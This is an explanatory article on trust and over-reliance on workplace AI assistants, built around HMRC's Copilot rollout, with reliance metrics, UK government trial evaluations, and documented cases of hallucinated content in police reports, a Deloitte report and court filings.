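# Trust and over-reliance on AI assistants at work

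## What is the difference between relying on an AI assistant and trusting it?

An AI assistant is a program built on a large language model that drafts, summarises, searches or answers questions for a worker. By April 2026, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, had rolled out 29,000 licences for one such product, Microsoft 365 Copilot (Horton, *HMRC rolls out 29,000 Copilot licences*, 2026). Many times a day, staff with a licence must decide whether to send a draft as it stands, check it first, or set it aside and do the work themselves. They usually don't know how often the assistant gets that kind of task wrong. What reaches the taxpayer depends on what staff do with the draft, which can differ a good deal from how they feel about the tool, though people tend to discuss the decision as a matter of trust.

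### What a workplace assistant does

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. It generates text by repeating that prediction, adding each new piece to the text so far. The model contains nothing about a particular taxpayer's file or last week's change of policy, so a workplace assistant adds a search step, called retrieval-augmented generation. When a worker types a question, the software searches the documents and emails that the worker has permission to open and copies the most relevant passages into the model's input with the question. The model then generates an answer from all of it. In a UK government trial of Copilot in late 2024, most of the participating organisations confined the tool to internal sources of this kind, according to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365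 Copilot Experiment* (2025). An agent carries out a series of actions itself, while an ordinary assistant only produces text for a person to use. HMRC was about to switch on Copilot agents when Horton wrote.

Searching first helps because it gives the model real documents to draw on, but errors can enter at every step. Suppose a caseworker asks for the deadline for appealing a penalty. The search may return outdated guidance or miss the right page. The model may blend two rules into one. If the passages contain no deadline, the model may still produce one, because such letters normally include a date at that point and a false date fits the sentence as well as a true one. Output that is false or invented but presented as fact is usually called a hallucination. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin point out in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) that correct and hallucinated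 answers can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Readers who judge a colleague's memo partly by its coherence can't rely on that to judge the assistant's answers.

HMRC has said that it tests AI output for hallucinations and inaccuracies, and that trained caseworkers make the final decision in compliance cases, according to TaxProf Blog's *AI Use Helps UK Tax Authority Recover About 8 Billion Annually* (2025). This is a form of human oversight, in which a person reviews, corrects or stops what an AI system does. It protects the taxpayer only if the caseworker can tell when to follow the output and when not to.

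### Attitude, behaviour and the tool itself

Relying on an AI assistant means acting on its output, whatever one believes about it. Trust is an attitude, the expectation that the assistant will do what one needs when one cannot be sure that it will. Trustworthiness is how far the assistant deserves that trust for a given task. A worker on a deadline may send a draft she has doubts about, while a colleague who thinks highly of the assistant may reject one of its answers because he knows the case. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a client who does not trust the bank's adviser but concludes that following the advice is still the best option.

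*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compared trust, measured by a questionnaire, with reliance, measured by how often people followed an AI system's recommendations. The correlation was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in reliance. If a staff survey found high trust in Copilot, the employer would therefore still know rather little about what staff do with its drafts.

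The philosopher Annette Baier drew a similar distinction in "Trust and Antitrust" (1986), between trusting people and merely relying on them. In her example, Kant's neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were counting on his habits and not on his good will towards them. Trust in Baier's sense depends on good will, so someone who trusts a person can be betrayed, while someone who relies on an object such as a stool cannot.

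Engineers who study how pilots and plant operators use autopilots and alarms define trust without requiring good will from the thing trusted. "Trust in Automation", a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See, defines it as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See argue that operators base this attitude on what the automation does, how it works and what its designers built it for. Trust then guides reliance but doesn't determine it, because workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also matter. Their goal was calibrated trust, which matches the tool's actual reliability on each task. A caseworker with calibrated trust might accept an AI assistant's meeting summary after a glance but look up every tax threshold.

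In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley defined four terms for describing reliance on automation. "Use" is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. "Misuse" is relying on it too much, and "disuse" is neglecting it when it would help. "Abuse" is when designers or managers automate a job without due regard for the people who then have to work with the result, which can lead those people to rely on it badly. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) attributes misuse to trusting a system more than its trustworthiness warrants, and disuse to trusting it too little.

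Over-reliance on a single output means accepting it when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring it when it is right. Psychologists link over-reliance particularly to automation bias and complacency. Automation bias is people's tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for and weighing evidence themselves. Complacency is monitoring a system less because it usually works.

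### Can anyone trust a tool?

If trust requires good will, then only people can be trusted, and talk of trusting Copilot is a mistake. The mistake may be harmful, since it draws attention away from the company that sells the software and the employer that deploys it. Jacovi and Miller accept that an AI system has no intentions of its own, but they reply that people attribute intentions to these systems anyway, so "reliance" in Baier's sense doesn't fully describe how people relate to them. This is a weak answer to the objection, because people who feel betrayed by software may simply be confused.

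To judge whether trust in a tool is well founded, Jacovi and Miller ask for an explicit "contract", a statement of what the tool is supposed to do, such as listing every action point in a meeting transcript. A tool is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can do what the contract states, and a person's trust is "warranted" if the tool's trustworthiness causes it. This can be tested by measuring people's trust, secretly making the tool better or worse, and measuring again. If trust does not change, it had some other cause. Staff who trust an assistant because its interface looks polished have unwarranted trust even when the assistant happens to be good, and they will go on trusting it after an update that makes it worse. Distrust can be warranted in the same way, and Jacovi and Miller think it desirable when a tool cannot do what its contract states.

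All of this is compatible with Baier's view. Warranted trust in a tool is well-founded confidence that it will perform, and if anyone is betrayed, the people behind the tool did it. Jacovi and Miller themselves class trust in the developer as trust between persons. But a caseworker deciding whether to send a letter needs only well-founded confidence in the tool.

Confidence in an AI tool can rest on its average accuracy or on knowledge of where it fails. Jacovi and Miller imagine a model that answers yes-or-no questions and is right half the time, no better than chance. If the user can see that it does well on one group of cases and badly on another, they can still rely on it for the first group. Schemmer and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which errors follow no pattern. Judging answers one by one then achieves nothing, and accuracy is highest if the person always follows the tool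 when it is right more often than they are, and never follows it otherwise. An average accuracy figure is enough to apply that rule, but deciding case by case requires knowing where the tool fails.

### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) say that people should follow a recommendation if and only if it is correct. People can't apply this rule when they are deciding, because they don't yet know which recommendations are correct. Researchers apply it afterwards, and a decision they score as over-reliance may have been reasonable given what the person knew at the time.

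To apply it, researchers have a person answer a question alone, show them the advice, and let them answer again. The first answer matters. Without it, an observer who sees a correct final answer that matches the advice cannot tell whether the advice helped or the person knew all along. Schemmer and colleagues use the three steps to define two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share of them in which the person switched to the right answer.
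- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share of them in which the person kept the right answer.

Each score runs from 0 to 1. A person who scored 1 on both would have told good advice from bad every time the advice contradicted them.

In an invented example, a caseworker named Asha must allow or refuse 100 expense claims, and an expert later settles the right answers. Alone, Asha gets 70 right and the assistant gets 80. They are both right on 60 claims and both wrong on 10. Only the assistant is right on 20, and only Asha is right on 10, so the advice contradicts her on 30 claims. She switches to the assistant's answer on 15 of the 20 claims where only the assistant is right, which gives a RAIR of 15/20, or 0.75. She keeps her own answer on 4 of the 10 claims where only she is right, which gives an RSR of 4/10,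 or 0.40. If she never changes an answer that the assistant confirms, she finishes with 60 + 15 + 4 = 79 right.

Her final answer matches the assistant's on 91 claims, made up of the 70 where they agreed from the start, the 15 good switches and the 6 bad ones. Suppose Ben and Carla start with the same first answers and see the same advice, while Dev accepts whatever the assistant produces.

| Worker | Final answers matching the assistant | RAIR | RSR | Right at the end | Wrong outputs accepted |
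|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 91 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 79 | 16 |
| Ben | 91 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 89 | 11 |
| Carla | 91 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 71 | 20 |
| Dev | 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 80 | 20 |

Asha, Ben and Carla each accept the assistant's answer 91% of the time, and each switches to it in 21 of 30 disagreements. Yet Ben gets 18 more claims right than Carla. A manager who saw only the acceptance rate could not tell the three apart. Dev, who checks nothing, gets one more claim right than Asha, so her checking made her results slightly worse. Only Ben does better than both the unaided worker and the unaided assistant, which is Schemmer and colleagues' condition for appropriate reliance.

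The last column gives the undetected error rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong and pass the human check. In Asha's case it is 16%. Unlike both ratios, it includes the 10 claims on which she and the assistant made the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues exclude cases where the advice confirms the person's first answer, because nobody can tell whether the person was relying on the tool or on themselves. That is reasonable in a study of how advice changes minds, but the distinction makes no difference to someone whose claim HMRC wrongly refused, so an employer needs the undetected error rate as well as the ratios.

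In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people recruited online judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. With plain advice, the RAIR was 0.30 and the RSR 0.72, so the participants' main fault was ignoring good advice. Highlighting the words behind the AI system's verdict raised the RAIR to 0.39, a borderline significant result, and barely changed the RSR. These figures are a poor guide to reliance in offices because the researchers chose the reviews so that the advice was right exactly half the time, and ignoring advice of that quality does almost no harm.

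Other experiments show why a single measure of reliance is not enough. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led people to take more good advice (a higher RAIR) than explanations that only highlighted features, but to resist less bad advice (a lower RSR) than no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the overall score for appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and the explanations did not measurably help them tell right advice from wrong.

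Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 such studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026). Eight of the studies reported agreement rates and eight reported switching rates, but neither measure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. Raees and Papangelis recommend that researchers agree on a standard set of measures that separate correct from incorrect advice, and treat trust ratings only as evidence of perception. They also want equal attention to over-reliance, which 13 studies measured, and under-reliance, which only eight measured. Finally, they call for realistic tasks, measurements over time, and participants who know the work. Twenty of the 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers.

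They found that nearly all these measures are designed for advice that is either right or wrong, which is a problem for anyone studying Copilot. A drafted letter can be sound in four paragraphs and wrong in the fifth, and when the assistant writes the first draft, there is no earlier human answer to compare it with. The ratios also record only whether a person switched answers. Blanchard and colleagues separate being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it, because people can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and miss the error. Most of the studies they reviewed measured only reliance, so the earlier steps had to be inferred.

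Someone also has to know the right answer, as the researcher does in an experiment. Ground-truth feedback, meaning that a person learns soon after a decision whether it was correct, is much harder to get at work. For example, a caseworker who sends a letter with the wrong appeal deadline may hear about the mistake months later, or never.

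## What was known about Copilot's reliability when HMRC rolled it out?

Caseworkers who seldom hear about their own mistakes need someone else to measure how often the assistant is wrong. By the time HMRC launched Copilot in October 2025, several UK departments, including HMRC, had tested it with thousands of staff. Their evaluators mostly asked staff how much time it saved and how much they liked it. The answers are weak evidence of how often Copilot was wrong, and when one department watched people at work, it found reason to doubt the time savings they reported as well.

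### The cross-government trial

The Government Digital Service (GDS), which leads digital work across UK government, ran the largest trial from 30 September to 31 December 2024. It covered 20,000 staff in 12 organisations, none of which had previously tried Copilot with more than 300 licences. GDS set out to measure the tool's value, defined as gains in efficiency, task completion and user satisfaction. It collected usage figures from Microsoft's dashboard, held five focus groups and, near the end, ran a survey that 7,115 people answered.

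The headline result, a saving of 26 minutes a day, came from that survey. Respondents chose a band for the time they saved, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". GDS took the midpoint of each band, counted the top one as 60 minutes, and averaged them across respondents. That adds up to 13 days over a working year. Satisfaction averaged 7.7 out of 10, and 82% of users did not want to go back to working without Copilot. However, 17% noticed no clear time saving, and policy staff had trouble when their sources held conflicting opinions.

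GDS also wanted to find out whether AI tools improve the quality of work, but it again relied on users' opinions, and nobody marked a sample of the documents. Accuracy appears in the findings only as a concern some participants raised. One in finance thought Copilot struggled with complex data that needed context, and one in HR feared that errors in grievance cases would damage the organisation's reputation. Comments like these can help an employer decide where to look for errors, but not work out how many there are, because people can only report the errors they noticed.

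The research did not cover agents because Microsoft introduced them partway through. Some participants tried them anyway and found that an agent working from a OneDrive folder had trouble identifying which documents its answer came from. This is a serious fault because people are supposed to check the tool's output, and a worker who can't find the source has to repeat the search by hand, which loses much of the time saved.

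In a statement to UK Parliament (2025), the government described the trial's methodology as "robust". That description is defensible as far as finding out whether civil servants liked Copilot and felt faster with it, because the sample was large and the reported time savings were similar across most grades and professions. The methodology was not robust for finding out whether the drafts were correct.

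### What two departments found

The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) had 1,000 licences in the same trial and ran its own evaluation alongside it (DBT, 2025). About 70% of its participants had volunteered, and DBT picked the rest at random. Its evaluators used diaries, 19 interviews and observed tasks. Civil Service World reported in *Copilot* that only 32% of participants filled in the diaries. According to the department's own summary, Thomas and Woolgar's *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (2025), 72% of users were satisfied, though people in policy and legal roles got less out of the tool.

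The observed tasks are the most informative part of the trial because the evaluators could look at the work itself. According to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*, people using Copilot made PowerPoint slides about seven minutes faster on average, but the slides were worse and needed correcting. Data analysis in Excel took longer with Copilot and was less accurate, although the diaries had suggested that Copilot might save time on it. If people can believe they are saving time on a task that takes them longer, every figure based on their own estimates needs caution, including the 26 minutes.

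The observations covered only a few tasks, using the version of Copilot available in late 2024. Spreadsheets were a minor use, with no more than 23% of licence holders in the cross-government trial using Copilot in Excel at any point. A poor result on spreadsheets is therefore weak evidence for HMRC about letters and summaries. DBT staff also found hallucinations, Civil Service World reported, but a count of the hallucinations users noticed doesn't measure how many errors they missed.

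The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, added a comparison group. Its trial ran from October 2024 to March 2025 and involved 3,549 staff. *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* drew on a survey of 1,716 people who had Copilot and 2,535 who didn't. Users saved an average of 19 minutes a day, and 73% of them thought their work had improved (Markson, 2026, *Copilot trial*). The evaluators estimated that, on a seven-point scale, users rated the quality of their own work 0.49 points higher than non-users did, and their job satisfaction 0.56 points higher (Technology Record, *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction*).

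DWP did not hand out the licences at random and took no measurements before the trial, so the staff with Copilot may already have been happier in their jobs, or more confident in their work, than the comparison group. The trial again relied on users' own views of quality. It concentrated on central office staff and left out Jobcentres, where staff deal directly with claimants and probably do the DWP work most like an HMRC caseworker's.

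Some of the evidence also came late. Markson wrote about the DWP results in February 2026, nearly four months after HMRC's launch. The Department for Business and Trade tested another assistant, Redbox, from December 2024 to March 2025, but did not publish its evaluation, *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), until 28 September 2026. That was eighteen months after the trial ended, a long time for a technology that changes this quickly, and HMRC's staff had by then been using Copilot for almost a year.

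### Sixty minutes a week or 130?

HMRC's own trial had a better design. Phase III allocated 3,000 licences at random across departmental roles, according to *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline*, by Collab365 Spaces, a site for people who work with Microsoft's office software. Participants reported saving 2–3% of their working week, which HMRC put at about 60 minutes for a full-time employee after adjusting for uneven use and for bias in who answered the survey.

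Saving 26 minutes a day comes to 130 minutes over five days, more than twice as much. NHS England reported the highest figure, 43 minutes saved a day in a trial with 30,000 people, and began giving Copilot to 505,000 staff in June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *NHS England rolls out Microsoft 365 Copilot to 505,000 staff*).

| Trial | People with Copilot | Reported saving | Over a five-day week |
|---|---|---|---|
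| NHS England | 30,000 | 43 minutes a day | 215 minutes |
| Cross-government | 20,000 | 26 minutes a day | 130 minutes |
| DWP | 3,549 | 19 minutes a day | 95 minutes |
| HMRC Phase III | 3,000, chosen at random | 2–3% of the week | about 60 minutes |

HMRC's work may suit Copilot less well than other departments' work. But the study designs could explain much of the gap even if Copilot is equally useful across departments. Volunteers tend to expect a tool to help them, while a random sample includes people who would never have asked for it.

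Keen Copilot users seem to have been more likely to answer the cross-government trial's survey. About 20% of licence holders did not use Copilot in a typical 30-day period, yet only 2% of survey respondents had never used it. The two measures differ a little, since someone could use Copilot once in October and never again. DBT's usage data suggest the same. Its licence holders averaged 1.14 Copilot actions per working day, Computing reported, while 39% of respondents to the cross-government survey said they used the tool several times a day.

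If the 7,115 respondents did save 26 minutes a day and the other 12,885 licence holders saved only 4, the average for all 20,000 would be about 12 minutes a day, or an hour a week, which is HMRC's figure. Nobody knows how much time the people who didn't reply saved, but the two trials could be reconciled without an extreme assumption.

The lower figure is the better guide for a department deciding whether to buy licences for everyone. It may be too low for HMRC's rollout, where staff had to take a course before they got a licence, since people who finish a course are probably keener than a random sample. Both figures are self-reports, and random allocation doesn't correct the kind of misjudgement that DBT found with spreadsheets.

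Even a perfect measure of time saved would be a bad proxy for reliability, because checking Copilot's output takes time. Suppose a letter takes 20 minutes to write without Copilot. A worker who spends 5 minutes producing a draft with Copilot and 10 checking it against the file saves 5 minutes. A colleague who skips the check saves 15. The colleague would look more successful in a survey of time saved, and a department's productivity figures would improve if its staff gradually stopped checking.

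### From launch to agents

HMRC started its rollout in October 2025 with 32,000 licences and planned to reach 50,000 in 2026. Horton (2025) reported in *HMRC Launches Largest Government Copilot Rollout* that a pilot had projected savings of two million hours a year. Across 50,000 people, that is 40 hours each, or a little under an hour a week, so HMRC seems to have planned on something close to its own cautious figure rather than the cross-government one.

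Staff had to complete a 90-minute course before HMRC activated their Copilot licence. Simon Price, the department's director of insight, AI and innovation, wrote that the course was meant to reinforce human oversight and judgement wherever HMRC uses AI. He also pointed out that Copilot's answers come with citations, which readers can check.

Some colleagues objected, either on principle or because they had read about AI going wrong. Price found some of their examples "scary" but thought that following responsible AI principles could have prevented them. "Tools are only fit for certain tasks, not for all," he wrote. This advice is sensible, but it leaves staff to work out for themselves which tasks those are. The trials had given them little guidance beyond DBT's results for slides and spreadsheets and the focus groups' warnings about nuance and context.

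Sources differ on how many people got Copilot. Computer Weekly's *HMRC rolls out Microsoft Copilot AI* describes the 32,000 as licences the department had invested in. HMRC's *Annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives 28,000 licences issued in the year to March 2026, and the department's chief AI officer put the number at 29,000 that April. HMRC probably bought a batch and issued the licences gradually as people finished their training. It had trained 25,549 employees on Copilot by December 2025, according to National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training*, and the annual report gives a total of over 32,000 for the year. On any of these counts, roughly two in five of HMRC's staff had a licence by spring 2026.

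In December 2025, Daljit Rehal, HMRC's chief digital and information officer, told Bloomberg Tax that the department was still "at the early stages" of monitoring productivity gains and expected to see them in full over the next three years, according to TaxProf Blog.

In April 2026 HMRC appointed its first chief AI officer, James Mitton, who described the next steps that month at a conference Horton covered. The agents HMRC was about to switch on in Copilot Chat were meant to give the whole organisation "fairly potent AI tools that they can safely play with". Mitton also wanted staff to use AI on "Official Sensitive" material. Official is the lowest of the government's three security classifications, and the Sensitive marking is for Official information that could do more harm if leaked. Both steps went beyond what the cross-government trial had evaluated. GDS had left agents out, and fears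 about sensitive data had held back some participants. Collab365 Spaces reported that 46% of non-users in HMRC's Phase III trial cited security and data privacy concerns.

Mitton said it was "almost impossible" to keep track of all the AI activity in the department, where teams had sometimes bought similar tools without knowing about each other. He was setting up a centre of excellence with a single point of entry for new projects. Three months later, HMRC's annual report described an AI Board and delivery team that coordinate the use of AI and provide "rigorous oversight". Both accounts may be accurate if the board sees the large projects and misses the small ones, but then HMRC can't know the error rates of the tools used in those small projects.

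The large sums that HMRC credits to AI have almost nothing to do with Copilot. Mitton attributed a benefit of £8 billion over the last couple of years to "the less exciting side of AI", meaning established methods such as machine learning used to find unpaid tax. The annual report's figure of £10 billion for 2025–26 covers AI and advanced analytics together. Even if those systems work very well, that gives a caseworker no more reason to trust a letter drafted by Copilot.

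The annual report repeats HMRC's main reassurance to the public, that trained caseworkers make the final decisions. Microsoft, which sells Copilot, similarly says in *How HMRC is building a world-class AI-driven tax system for the UK* that a human reviews and signs off decisions. HMRC also says it follows central government's AI frameworks and has tested its approach to AI ethics with outside experts.

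HMRC's promise that a human would make the final decision doesn't cover most of what Copilot produces, because staff were given the tool for search, summarising and writing. Suppose a taxpayer appeals against a late-filing penalty and explains in one of six letters that she was in hospital, but Copilot leaves this out of its summary. A trained caseworker who relies on the summary could wrongly reject the appeal without ever seeing the error, even though a human made the final decision as promised.

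HMRC has since moved AI closer to casework. It piloted automatic summaries of phone calls during 2025–26, and in October 2026 it gave the software company Salesforce a 15-year contract that includes AI tools for caseworkers (Ingham, 2026, *HMRC hands Salesforce 15-year contract to bring AI into tax services*).

### The case for going ahead

HMRC had good reasons not to wait for better evidence. Much of what people do with Copilot is low-stakes. In the cross-government survey, about a third of respondents used it daily in Teams and a third in Outlook, for meetings and email. If a meeting summary misses an action point, someone who attended will probably notice, and little harm is done if nobody does. Staff can judge for themselves whether Copilot is good enough for this kind of work. The argument is weaker for sensitive files and agents, and HMRC was extending the same licence to both within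 seven months of the launch.

Before Copilot arrived, colleagues and managers already caught some of the mistakes officials made in letters. It is therefore fair to compare Copilot with unaided staff, and an assistant that gets one letter in twenty wrong could still do better than a tired caseworker in January. But the existing reviews may not suit Copilot's drafts. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Evaluation findings* reports that, in one survey from an earlier Australian government trial, 61% of managers could not confidently identify Copilot's output. Managers who can't tell which drafts came from the assistant can't check those drafts differently.

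Staff also needed access to Copilot to learn to use it. Price argued that using it is a skill that takes time to develop, and the Government Digital Service found that people who were more familiar with AI reported larger savings. The causation could run the other way, since people stick with tools that suit their work. Withholding Copilot until someone had measured its errors would also have disadvantaged some staff more than most. One participant with dyspraxia found emails "so much easier" with Copilot, and a dyslexic colleague felt more comfortable with the tone of their writing.

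Delay could lose HMRC a lot of staff time. If 28,000 people each save an hour a week, the total equals the working time of about 750 full-time staff. Microsoft also keeps changing the product. It made several additions during the three-month cross-government trial, so an error rate from late 2024 would have been out of date by the launch.

These are strong arguments for starting before all the evidence was in, but HMRC could still measure errors while staff use the tool. If experienced caseworkers spent 20 minutes checking each of 300 randomly chosen Copilot summaries against the file, the work would take 100 hours, less than 0.5% of the time the rollout is supposed to save in a single week. If 5% of those summaries were wrong, the true error rate would probably be between about 3% and 8%. HMRC could repeat the check for other kinds of work and after each major update.

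A caseworker reading an AI summary needs to know how often such summaries leave something out. HMRC may already have figures on this from its own tests of AI output. The account of Copilot in its annual report gives the numbers of licences issued and people trained.

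## What has happened when unchecked output was wrong?

Nobody outside HMRC can say what its caseworkers have missed. Elsewhere, judges, inspectors and journalists have since 2023 traced false statements in official papers to AI assistants and recorded who passed them on. One of the best-documented British cases involved Copilot.

### A football match that never took place

Maccabi Tel Aviv played Aston Villa in Birmingham on 6 November 2025 without their own fans. Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises the city council on the safety of sports events, had recommended banning them after hearing from West Midlands Police. On 24 October the police gave the group a written report which stated that Maccabi's last match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Sir Andy Cooke, then chief inspector of constabulary, reported in *Inspection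 of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026) that someone from the force had traced the claim to a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination".

Anyone who looked up West Ham's fixtures for that season would have caught the error in a minute or so. The force also had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating material, but Cooke found that some of the report's contents had bypassed it and that the commander responsible for intelligence took no part in preparing the report. The officer who wrote the report had approval from the most senior level of the force. Several people could have stopped the claim, and each may have assumed that somebody else had checked it.

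The Sunday Times raised doubts about the report in November, after asking the Dutch police about its account of disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam. On 1 December MPs asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about the West Ham match. He said the reference came from "social media scraping" and denied that it came from an AI search. On 6 January he told them that the force did not use AI and that the reference had come from a Google search. Six days later he wrote that it had come from Copilot. According to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), staff had used Copilot without authorisation and nobody had told Guildford before he gave evidence. The MPs accepted that he had not meant to mislead them, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

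The invented match, the best-known part of the affair, can't have caused the original ban, because the advisory group confirmed its advice on 16 October, eight days before the match appeared in a report. Other errors came earlier, in a letter about the Amsterdam disorder that a police commander sent the group on 10 October. The committee found that some of the letter's questionable information came from an AI search. The letter included the claim, for example, that "people were thrown into the river". The Dutch police told Cooke that one person, a Maccabi supporter, had gone into a canal, apparently thrown in by a pro-Palestinian group. The committee did not establish which claims came from Copilot.

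People at the force also made mistakes without AI. The report stated that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match, but the Dutch police put the number at 1,200. Guildford later called the force's figure a "professional assumption". Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case, and staff who accept whatever fits their view will miss a colleague's error as easily as Copilot's.

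Guildford stepped down in January 2026. In August the IOPC, which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, said it was investigating him, a senior officer and a staff member for possible gross misconduct, and two other officers for possible misconduct. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC had not yet decided whether any of the five had a case to answer.

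### A consultant's footnotes

Deloitte's Australian firm charged Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations A$440,000 for a report on the Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The report, dated 4 July 2025, cited three academic works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025).

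A welfare academic noticed the errors and contacted a journalist, whose enquiry is among the papers that the department, DEWR, released under freedom of information law. One of the references was to a book about Australia's benefits agency that does not exist. It named a legal scholar as the author and gave a publisher, a year and page numbers. These details made it look as if someone had consulted the book, but they also made the reference easy to check in the publisher's catalogue.

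After the story appeared on 22 August, the Department of Finance asked Deloitte to account for the footnotes. In early October a corrected version replaced the original, with more than a dozen false references and footnotes removed. Deloitte admitted using AI and agreed to refund part of the fee. In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" but did not mention AI. Like West Midlands Police, the firm had a checking procedure that its staff had not followed.

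### Court cases that do not exist

Courts have collected more examples than anyone else, partly because each side in a lawsuit has reason to check the other's citations. The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca* in New York in June 2023, in which a lawyer filed judgments invented by ChatGPT. An early British example was *Harber v HMRC*, decided that December. Felicity Harber had appealed against a penalty for failing to tell HMRC about a capital gains tax liability. She gave the First-tier Tribunal summaries of nine earlier decisions in which taxpayers with similar excuses had won. She said a friend in a solicitor's office had provided them.

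None of the nine cases Harber cited was real. HMRC's representative and the tribunal both searched for them without success, and the tribunal concluded that an AI system such as ChatGPT had generated them. It accepted that Harber had not known this and dismissed her appeal on its merits. Checking caught the false citations here, but the tribunal pointed out that such citations waste public money and delay other people's cases.

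Harber had no lawyer. In *Ayinde*, a June 2025 judgment covering two claims, the High Court set out what it expects of lawyers. In one claim, a barrister for a man suing Haringey council over his housing had cited five cases that do not exist, which the council's lawyers discovered when they tried to find them. She denied using AI to produce them. In the other, a solicitor for a man suing Qatar National Bank had relied on his client's own research, and 18 of the 45 authorities in the papers did not exist.

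Dame Victoria Sharp, giving the judgment, held that lawyers who use AI for research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources. They have the same duty when they rely on someone else's AI research, just as they would if a trainee had done the work. The court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned of sanctions ranging from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and referral to the police.

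On this view, people who sign a document are responsible for its errors, however they got in. In December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court took the same position in a case where a lawyer could not explain two fictitious citations and denied using AI to write that part of her brief. The judges did not determine where the citations came from, but repeated that lawyers must verify their sources whether or not they use AI, as Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026) reported.

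A public prosecutor in England made a similar error after *Ayinde*. In April 2026 a senior lawyer at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record of the decision cited *R v J*, a Court of Appeal judgment that does not exist, three times, according to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026), a blog account of the High Court's ruling. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. The boy's lawyers discovered the false citation only after the CPS sent them the record in October. The judges found the senior lawyer's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error had not affected the outcome.

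The Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer in an internet search, though the court made no finding on this. If so, the prosecutor may not have thought of herself as using an AI assistant, and restricting Copilot licences would not have prevented the error. The CPS responded that it does not use AI to make legal decisions and that a person always checks AI output, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026) in the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес, which relayed the Guardian's story. HMRC gives the public a similar assurance. The CPS had already admitted in February that one of its lawyers relied on non-existent judgments in an extradition case, which is the earlier case alluded to in the headline of Rose (2026), *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

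No court, inspector or major news organisation appears to have documented a case in which HMRC's own staff passed on wrong AI output. The closest case is a dispute about disclosure. In December 2023 Thomas Elsbury, a specialist in research and development tax relief, asked HMRC whether its compliance team used tools such as ChatGPT. According to SCL's *First Tier Tribunal considers FOI request regarding use of generative AI tools* (2025), HMRC first confirmed that it held relevant information but withheld it, and later decided that it should have refused to say whether it held any. The tribunal found this change of position "untenable". The law firm Ropes & Gray reported that the tribunal also said HMRC's silence reinforced the belief that caseworkers were using AI, perhaps without authorisation. HMRC's refusal to answer makes mistakes harder for outsiders to find, though it isn't evidence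 that any were made.

### What the case counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a worldwide database of court decisions about hallucinated material. It held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334. The number per quarter has begun to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin largely attributes the fall to better AI models and tools. He doesn't think there are "that many cases, all things considered", he told Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

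He may well be right about the models. More people use AI each year, so even a steady count would suggest that invented citations were becoming rarer per filing. But part of the decline may be due to delays in finding cases. The four figures for 2026 add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 from earlier years. Only 712 were in the database when 2025 ended, so Charlotin seems to have found about a quarter of the older cases after that. If he has missed the same share of the third quarter's cases, the true figure for that quarter is about 500, and the count did not fall between the first quarter and the third.

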